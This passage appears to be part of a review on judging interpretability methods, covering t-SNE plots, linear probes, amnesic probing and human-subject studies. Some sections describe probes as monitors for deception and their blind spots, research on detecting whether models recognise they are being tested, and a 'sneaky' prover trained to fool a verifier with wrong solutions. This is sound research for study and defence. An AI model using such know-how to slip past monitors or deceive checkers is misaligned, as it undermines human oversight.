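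t-SNE can also hide clusters and outliers. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall average. In so many dimensions, the added point was closer to most points than they were to one another, so it became their nearest neighbour and the clusters disappeared from the plot. They also proved that for large datasets t-SNE cannot place one point further from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of their cloud, however extreme that point is in the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while PCA kept most of the frauds apart. This is a serious limitation for an auditor looking for a few abnormal activations.

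Running the procedure several times is only a partial safeguard. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) repeatedly plotted 31 datasets with UMAP, a method related to t-SNE. In some cases the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. But 1,000 runs on a three-dimensional cloud of random points agreed almost perfectly and still showed dense and sparse areas that came from noise. Adding a little noise to the data before each run and taking the median plot helped expose such patterns.

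There is a good case for using t-SNE despite these problems. Bergam and colleagues summarise earlier proofs that it separates clusters that are round and far enough apart in the data. In Li and Mossel's example with ten clusters, t-SNE separates the clusters but PCA does not. They add that the proofs assume settings different from those people normally use, and that for some high-dimensional data the best solution by t-SNE's own criterion puts nearly all the points in a tiny area. Useful plots may therefore depend on stopping t-SNE before it reaches that solution.

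Well-separated clusters in the data produce clusters in a low-dimensional plot, but a plot can also show clusters when the data has no well-separated ones. Such plots are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses but a poor way to confirm them, though scientists often use them for both. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretation was common.

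### From a circle to a mechanism

A plot can suggest a specific algorithm, which researchers can then test. For example, if a network that does addition modulo 31 places the numbers 0 to 30 evenly around a circle, it can add two numbers by adding their angles, and sums of 31 or more wrap around to the start.

High explained variance is informative in itself here, because the embeddings are the network's only source of information about which numbers it has received. If two components explained exactly 100% of the embeddings' variance, all the information about the numbers that reaches the later layers would have to lie in the plane they span. That conclusion doesn't follow at 95%, because the remaining 5% could still distinguish one number from another.

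Even a plot in which a network's embeddings form a perfect circle does not by itself show which algorithm the network has learned. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with circular embeddings can do modular addition by different algorithms. One adds the angles, as a person would on a clock face, and another starts by averaging the two positions.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. They found that it represented the numbers as waves at five main frequencies, each corresponding to a circle, and worked out how it combined these waves. Removing the parts of the computation at the main frequencies ruined the network's performance, while removing the other frequencies did not. This is evidence, which a plot alone could not provide,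 that the network relies on the circles.

Baek and colleagues report no such interventions on their harmonic circles. They could move the embedding of x one place around the circle and check that the answer changes by the corresponding amount. They could also delete the plane of the circle, which should reduce accuracy to chance (about 3% for 31 possible answers), then restore it and delete the other 14 dimensions, which should have little effect on accuracy.

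The transformer with five frequencies also shows that explained variance doesn't measure how well researchers understand a network. Five circles of equal size occupy ten dimensions, so two components would explain only 20% of the variance, and a PCA plot might look like a formless cloud. In a harmonic model with one circle, two components would explain all of the variance. One circle is simpler to describe than five, but researchers have a tested account of how the five-circle network adds, while for the harmonic model they so far have only a plot.

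## Probe accuracy

A plot shows the directions that vary most in a model's activations. Researchers train a probe on labels for a particular property, so the probe can find that property even when it accounts for very little of the variance. If a probe is more accurate on a model trained with a new method than on a baseline model, this may look like direct evidence that the method made the model more interpretable.

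To train a linear probe, researchers run labelled examples through the finished model, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a classifier that predicts the labels from h. The probe gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Training adjusts only A and b. The probe's accuracy is the share of new examples for which the most probable label is correct. With two labels, high accuracy means a flat boundary through the activation space puts most examples on the correct side. For instance, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B.

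High probe accuracy is less impressive when one label is much more common than the others. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to label the names of people, places and other entities from the activations of BERT, an early language model. It was 93.5% accurate, but always choosing the most common label would have scored 86.1%.

### Random labels as a control

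Even a wide margin over guessing may come from what the probe has learned and not from how the model organises its activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check this, and researchers still use it. They probed ELMo, another early language model, for the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as

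selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as good at memorising arbitrary tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their skill and their materials.

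They also compared two sets of activations, which is closer to the comparison needed to support a claim about a training method. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Word identity is probably easier to read from the first layer, and a probe that recognises a word can often guess its part of speech.

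Selectivity can mislead in such comparisons because the control score also depends on the model. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a control task run on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe learned 48.8% of the random tags from the trained model but only 35.8% from the copy. A training method could therefore raise selectivity just by making words harder to identify. Researchers who compare two models should report the real and control scores separately, so readers can see which one changed.

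Recent papers adapt the control to the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probe could rely on how far the model has got through its written reasoning, so the control labels depend on position instead of the word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports six cases in which a probe for an object's colour seemed successful, with the right answer among its top ten predictions at least 82% of the time. But there were only about eight colours, and probes trained on control labels did as well or better.

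A probe with a negative selectivity score may still have found something. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity during the training of two Pythia language models. For two grammatical properties, selectivity was below zero at every checkpoint because the control labels depended on word identity, which was easy to read, but it rose steadily during training.

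### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Let S be a sentence, T a property such as the parts of speech of its words, and R = f(S) the model's representation of the sentence. Processing S cannot add information about T, so the mutual information between T and R satisfies I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If different sentences always get different representations, then f has an inverse. Recovering S from R cannot add information either, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and the two quantities are equal.

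Pimentel and colleagues argued that a representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. The same would be true of a network with random weights, if it never gave two sentences the same representation. They concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the model. They also rejected the preference for simple probes, because a more accurate probe gives a better estimate of the information. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language.

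They accepted that a model might make information easier to extract, but left it to others to define "easier". Claims about interpretability depend on that ease. A text contains everything a model could work out from it, but nobody would call the raw text an interpretation of the model. A training method that makes a property readable with a simple probe has made a useful change, even if the total information is the same.

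Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already proposed a way to measure ease. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the code, she sends a small first block of t₁ labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels, the total length is

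L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next block. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples makes the later blocks cheap to send. A second version of the code, which charges directly for the complexity of the probe's weights, gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. Description length, measured with the version that includes the probe's weights, was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. The probe could learn both sets, but the random tags were harder to learn. Description length also changed much less than accuracy when Voita and Titov varied the probe's size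 or random seed.

However, description length and selectivity disagree about ELMo's layers. Encoding the real tags took 85 kilobits with the first layer and 103 with the second, so description length favours the first, while Hewitt and Liang's selectivity scores favour the second. Selectivity penalises a layer if words are easy to identify from it, and description length does not. If a training method scores better on only one of these measures, the researchers should say what they mean by information being easy to extract.

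The objection about information still affects how researchers design probes. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a simple symbolic environment to test whether language models represent the paths they decide not to take. In an exploratory test, a probe that could identify the chosen option could also identify the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of environments in which the unchosen path changed but the choice and the activations for the candidates stayed the same. Probe accuracy on these pairs was 52.1%, not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

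### Present but not used

A probe can reveal a property that the model does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the answer, and another set on the same number of ordinary examples. They then probed both sets for tense. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for other types of network, and for whether the subject or object was singular.

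Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, probe accuracy for tense in ordinary networks of the same type fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random embeddings, the past-tense training made little difference to probe accuracy. In an artificial task on strings of letters, probes could detect a randomly inserted letter that was irrelevant to the main task. Networks with smaller hidden layers did the main task equally well and kept less information about that letter. Lower probe accuracy after a new training method may therefore mean that the model has discarded information it didn't need, which an auditor might welcome.

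To find out whether a model uses a property, Elazar and colleagues removed it. Their procedure, amnesic probing, has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the activations so that the directions used by this probe disappear.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how its behaviour changes.

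They applied this to BERT's final layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Deleting many directions could lower accuracy regardless of what the directions represent, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
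| None | – | 94% | – |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect both part of speech and where phrases start at this layer, but BERT's predictions depended heavily only on part of speech. Removing grammatical relations also hurt predictions, but this is weaker evidence that BERT used them, because the removal took 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions and deleting 738 random directions hurt predictions almost as much. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to BERT's predictions was only 0.09, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

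The finding about phrases also depends on whether BERT can see the words it is predicting. It could in the table, but it was trained to predict hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing random directions.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Many researchers use a shorter test than amnesic probing. They delete only the direction w that a probe has found, replacing h with h − (h · w)w. They conclude that the model needed the property if its performance falls, and that it did not if its performance stays the same. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows.

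Suppose, for example, that a network stores the same value y in two units, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Deleting the value the probe reads leaves h = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second unit. Performance collapses if later layers rely on the first unit, even though y is still present, and doesn't change if they rely on the second, even though the network depends on y.

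Jiang trained 60 small networks of five types, including transformers and recurrent networks, on three tasks. In Parity, the network tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. In S₃, it tracks the order of three items as they are repeatedly rearranged. In Dyck, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting one direction from each network, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

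On Parity and S₃, deleting one direction lowered the networks' accuracy by 0 to 4.9%, which would suggest that the networks hardly used the values the probes had decoded. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, and measured what share of the network's accuracy advantage over chance disappeared. The average loss was between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 4%.

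In most of these combinations, Jiang made the deletion in the last of four layers, just before the output. The network could not give the correct answer unless that layer contained it in some form, so the near-zero effect of deleting one direction means the test failed. The opposite error is also possible. On Dyck, deleting a single direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly.

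Repeated removal also has limits. In one Parity network, it reduced a new probe to chance but the network still solved the task, so the answer must have survived in a form that a linear probe could not read. On Dyck, the procedure removed its maximum of 100 directions out of 128, and random deletions of that size were also destructive. With 32 directions, the difference was clear for transformers (83% against 4%) but less so for one type of recurrent network (57% against 28%). In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 removals brought the probe down to chance. Still, the basic check requires only one more probe, trained after the deletion to see whether the property has gone.

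### What a higher score says about a training method

When a linear probe is more accurate on a model trained with a new loss than on its matched baseline, the property may have become linearly decodable. For example, the baseline might have two units that each take the value 1 or −1, with the property present when they match. No straight line separates the matching pairs from the others, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right. If training with the new loss adds a unit that holds their product, a linear probe can get all four right, although the activations contain no new information. A probe with a hidden layer would do equally well on both models, so training one on each shows whether only the format has changed.

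A probe may also be more accurate on the new model because the property changes the activations by a larger amount. If the property shifts a unit's activation by 0.1 in the baseline and by 1 in the new model, and the noise is also ten times larger, then a probe trained without a penalty on its weights is equally accurate on both. But researchers usually penalise large squared weights, and the baseline's probe needs a weight ten times as large to produce the same output, so its penalty is a hundred times as large. Rescaling every unit to the same variance before training the probe removes the new model's advantage.

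Alternatively, the new loss may contain an auxiliary term that trains the layer to predict the property, as a concept bottleneck does with its concept labels. The probe then largely repeats the training objective, so its accuracy confirms that the training worked at that layer, but not that the rest of the model uses the result or that any other property has become easier to read. It would be more informative to test properties that aren't in the loss and to include a network with random weights for comparison. Scores from probes limited to a few units also need that comparison.

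Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, examined a case in which an auxiliary loss changed the model but had little effect through the activations it targeted. They worked with models that answer questions about images. Before answering, such a model produces a few latent tokens, which are vectors instead of words. An auxiliary loss pulls each latent vector hₜ towards vₜ, a representation of the relevant part of the image:

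loss = answer loss + 0.1 × mean squared error(hₜ, vₜ)

Zhang and colleagues trained five variants of one three-billion-parameter model and found that those with closer agreement between the two vectors tended to be less accurate, although researchers in this area had treated close agreement as a sign of quality. The ordinary variant had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with the targets and answered 70.2% of the questions in a visual search test correctly. A variant that built up the latent vectors in two stages reached 0.78 but answered only 57.1% correctly. Across the five variants, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was −0.94.

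Zhang and colleagues then corrupted the latent vectors by setting them to zero, adding noise or swapping in those from another question. The models' accuracy never changed by more than 4.2 points, or about eight of the 191 questions. Probes for the correct answer (A, B, C or D) scored between 49% and 69% at the point where the model produces its answer, but only 33% to 42% at the latent vectors. Always choosing A would have scored 37%. The models mostly did not use the latent vectors to carry the answer. They conclude that the auxiliary loss affected the models through the weights that all their computations share.

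The correlation is less well supported than the corruption result. Three variants scored within about two points of one another, so the correlation depends mainly on the other two, which built up their latent vectors in stages. All five trained with the auxiliary loss for at least part of the time, so the experiment cannot show how a model without it would have performed. But the corruption test shows why a team that adds an interpretability loss should not use the value of that loss as evidence of interpretability. The team needs to alter the targeted activations and check that the model's output changes accordingly.

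### How the choice of prompts affects the result

Researchers also have to choose the examples that define a property, and this choice can determine which model appears to represent it better. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied attempts to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Without training a classifier, the usual method averages the model's activations on prompts that announce a test, subtracts the average on prompts that look like ordinary use, and scores new examples by their position along the resulting direction.

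Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs and kept the task text identical. He applied every pair to four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models seemed better at recognising tests with 21 of the pairs and worse with the other 15. The correlation between the scores and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

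Directions from the same pair of prompts, computed on separate halves of the questions, were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37, so more test questions would not have solved this problem. The ranking of the models also depended on the prompts, so researchers need to average over prompts. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would take about nine pairs if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, and that no number would be enough if they differ as little as his own measurements indicate.

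The test questions were also a problem, because a classifier that only counted words could tell the test examples from the ordinary ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directions that Noël computed after scrambling the labels reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores for the four models. However, a correlation of 0.60 that one group had reported between score and model size fell only to 0.56 when Noël subtracted the advantage of picking the best layer.

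The main experiment covers one family of four models, and results from two other families were similar in direction but not in size. A trained probe might be more stable than a difference of averages, but researchers still have to choose its training examples. A team that compares its new model with a baseline on a single set of prompts could therefore get either answer, depending on the prompts. It should choose several sets in advance and report the result for each.

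### Probes as monitors

Probe evidence is strongest when the goal is detection. A developer might run a probe alongside a deployed model to flag signs of deception or a dangerous request. The probe can be useful for this without showing how the model works, even if the model does not use the information that the probe reads. A training method would be shown to help here if probes on the new model caught more cases than probes on the baseline model at the same false alarm rate.

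The test examples must differ from the training examples in ways that deployment might. They could come from other sources, topics and languages, or from attacks devised after the developers had fixed the probe and its alarm threshold. Such tests are especially important because a probe may rely on a feature that accompanied the behaviour in the training examples. If the model does not use that feature, the behaviour may later occur without it. A probe that separates clear truths from clear lies might also fail on a misleading half-truth.

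A useful monitor should also outperform a classifier that sees only the text, since otherwise there is little reason to read the activations. *Excess Separability* (2026) applies this standard to a different problem, detecting whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. It requires a control with random labels and a comparison with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

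Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a probe's usefulness when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 99% of dangerous requests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. The probe is 99% accurate, but only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If a new training method lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the probe still caught as many dangerous requests, accuracy would rise by less than one point, but reviewers would have about a tenth as many alarms to check.

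## Studies with human participants

A probe shows what a classifier can read from a model's activations. To find out whether people understand the model, researchers have to give people something to do, and they mostly use four kinds of task:

| Task | What participants do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Judge how clear a neuron, feature or explanation looks | People find a pattern or an account convincing |
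| Odd one out | Pick the item that does not belong with the others | The other items share a theme that people recognise |
| Prediction | Work out what the model will output on a new input | People can anticipate the model, whether or not they know its mechanism |
| Real work | Make a decision, check an answer or find an error | The model or explanation helps with that job |

Some studies ask participants to rate explanations. These ratings have no right answer, so they measure how plausible the explanations seem. Other studies measure simulatability by asking participants to predict what the model will do. Studies that give participants real work, such as auditing games in which teams search a model for hidden behaviour, are closest to what a safety auditor does.

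### Rating neurons in softmax linear unit models

The main evidence for the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which makes the units in a layer compete, comes from human ratings. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compared SoLU language models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). At each size, the two models had the same settings except for the new activation function and an extra normalisation step after it. Each SoLU model performed about as well as an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size, so any gain in interpretability did not come from weaker performance.

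Three of the researchers rated 660 randomly chosen neurons, 60 from each model. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages that activated it strongly, with the relevant words highlighted. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The neurons came in random order, and the raters did not know which model each one came from, which was important because they were judging their own method.

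| Model size | Neurons rated interpretable, ordinary model | Neurons rated interpretable, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers (four sizes) | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

Across the four smaller sizes, the gain of 25 percentage points is too large to be chance. If the neurons count as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 34 points. At 64 layers, the gain is five more neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise. They also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation without SoLU, and it scored about halfway between the other two, so the activation function may account for only part of the gain.

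All three raters accepted more of the SoLU neurons than of the ordinary ones, but the size of the difference depended on the rater. Each accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons, while one accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons and the other two about 40%. The stricter rater was less willing to ignore weak activations.

Blinding could not correct for the fact that raters saw only each neuron's strongest activations, taken from before the normalisation step. The next layer receives the values from after that step. Without normalisation, a SoLU model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. Normalisation restored the performance, but Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that it did so partly by bringing back features that SoLU had suppressed.

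One of them tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after normalisation. After normalisation, far more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word. He knew which examples came from before and which from after, so the check is less reliable than the main ratings, but the difference was large.

### What became of SoLU

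In 2022, Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because they could understand many neurons that they couldn't before. They later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the rating itself. They had hoped that a neuron with clean strong activations would usually be clean overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially in models designed to have clean strong activations. A measure that works reasonably well on ordinary models may therefore stop working on models built to score well on it.

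Some of the same researchers later tested stronger versions of the idea. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports training models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things. The researchers explain why with a model that has a single on/off neuron. Suppose text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is always followed by its own word.

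- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words. Its average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two features, even though nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a language model whose neurons each have one meaning, and instead applied sparse autoencoders to trained models. Other researchers have kept working on the broader idea, and the recent survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on interpretability by design that covers training with sparse features, weights and attention.

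### Odd words and matching images

Researchers can avoid some of the leniency of ratings by setting a task with a right answer. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) did this for topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of likely words. Participants saw five of a topic's most probable words and one intruder from another topic, in random order, and had to pick out the intruder. Most people pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If the topic has no clear theme, they have to guess, and will be right about one time in six.

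Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, and eight online workers did each set of ten tasks. The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen documents best, but people were worst at finding the intruders (words from other topics) in its topics. People usually did best with latent Dirichlet allocation, a simpler model. This is possibly because the correlated model learns related topics, so an intruder from a neighbouring topic may seem to fit. The model would then score worse for capturing a real relationship.

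In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a similar forced choice for units in image classifiers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units from nine models and recruited more than 1,900 people, with thirty people tested on each unit.

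When the examples were ordinary photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

In the main experiment, the two new images were those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images generated to excite the unit. The units that people understood best in the main experiment were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder version. The same weakness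 undermined the SoLU ratings, because a unit's most extreme examples are a poor guide to how it responds to other inputs.

Two of the results are relevant to training methods. One of the nine models was a version of the ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, though photographs were still far more helpful. The benefit of this training therefore depended on the kind of image people were shown. The researchers also found no meaningful link between how rarely a unit activates and how well people understand it. They did not test models trained for sparsity, but the result is a reason to test sparse activations with people before assuming they are easy to understand.

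### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured whether explanations help people predict the outputs of two classifiers. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier predicted whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

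In the first version of the test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They repeated the task with the same examples and new inputs, but with explanations added to the examples. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not succeed by giving the correct answers themselves. In the second version, participants saw an input with the model's output and predicted what the model would do after an edit to the input, first without an explanation and then with one. Half of the edits changed the output, so participants could not succeed by assuming that the output would stay the same.

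The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the features that contributed most to the output, Anchor gives a rule under which the output would probably stay the same, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the output. The prototype method shows the case most similar to the input from a set of typical cases that the model has learned. The composite combines all four. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

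| Explanation | Rating, reviews | Change in accuracy, reviews | Rating, income | Change in accuracy, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.8 | +1.0 | 5.4 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.9 | +1.7 | 5.0 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.5 | +3.7 | 4.2 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.9 | −1.9 | 4.6 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.5 | +3.8 | 5.1 | +0.3 |

The changes are in percentage points, with margins of error of 9 to 13 points. Only LIME's effect on the income task is clearly above zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by version of the test, the prototype method also had a clear benefit of 9.5 points for edited inputs. With ten comparisons in each grouping, neither result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

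Participants gave the composite the second-highest rating on the income task, but it had almost no measured benefit. Hase and Bansal also checked whether participants made better predictions after seeing explanations that they had rated more highly. On the income task, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, which is consistent with either no relationship or a useful one. More recently, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats a positive correlation between simulatability and people's evaluations as established, and therefore replaces the human participants with a trained model. Hase and Bansal's data are too imprecise to refute this, but they are a reason to measure the correlation for each new method.

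The prototype method is the only one of the four basic methods that requires a different model. Its classifier was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on reviews (80.6% against 80.9%) and slightly less accurate on income (81.9% against 83.5%). The experiment compared people's predictions before and after they saw explanations, but to support a claim about the training method, it would also have to compare people working with the prototype model to people working with the ordinary one.

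Simpler models are easier for people to follow by hand. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to run small models on given inputs and to work out how changing the input would change the output. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Nobody could run a language model by hand, so for large models the result applies at most to small parts or simplified descriptions.

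Newer studies have applied the prediction test to the explanations that language models write about themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design, with both people and language models making the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that human studies of this kind are hard to scale up, but a language model standing in for a person may bypass the explanation and work out the answer itself. Both papers study explanations rather than models trained to be interpretable. Steerling-8B is a model of the latter kind, and its developers did use human annotators.

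### Using a model to make decisions

People may predict a model's output well and still use the model badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. In four of them, the model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. The predictions were identical in the four groups with a model, so any difference between those groups came from the presentation.

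As expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its estimates more closely than the other groups did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct these mistakes.

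The second experiment repeated these findings with prices closer to the US average. In the third, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw coefficients were better at correcting the model than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. This suggests that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

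The explanation was perfectly faithful because the displayed coefficients were the entire model. It was also simple enough for people to predict the model's output, but it made them worse at noticing errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public, and a professional valuer might have spotted the odd layouts straight away. Still, the result shows that people who can predict a model won't necessarily catch its mistakes.

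Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, had some participants predict an AI system's decisions from its explanations and others make the decisions themselves with the system's help. The results of the prediction task did not carry over to the decision task, and people's trust and preferences did not match how well they decided. A team that wants to claim its method helps with audits should therefore test people on a task that resembles an audit.

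### Training models to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model so that people could check its work, and then measured whether they could. The model solved school mathematics problems in writing. Each round of training had two stages:

1. Train a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
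2. Train the large model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The next round starts with a new verifier whose training data include the solutions from earlier rounds, so it has to learn to resist the tricks that worked before. In the main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. When it was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, or as large as the prover, the solutions became hard to read.

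The researchers then gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, assigned at random. After excluding four contractors who did no better than guessing, the team had 15,983 judgements.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model with a reward for correct answers only. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at checking them. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check over the rounds, until they were as easy as the starting model's. The helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility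 tax.

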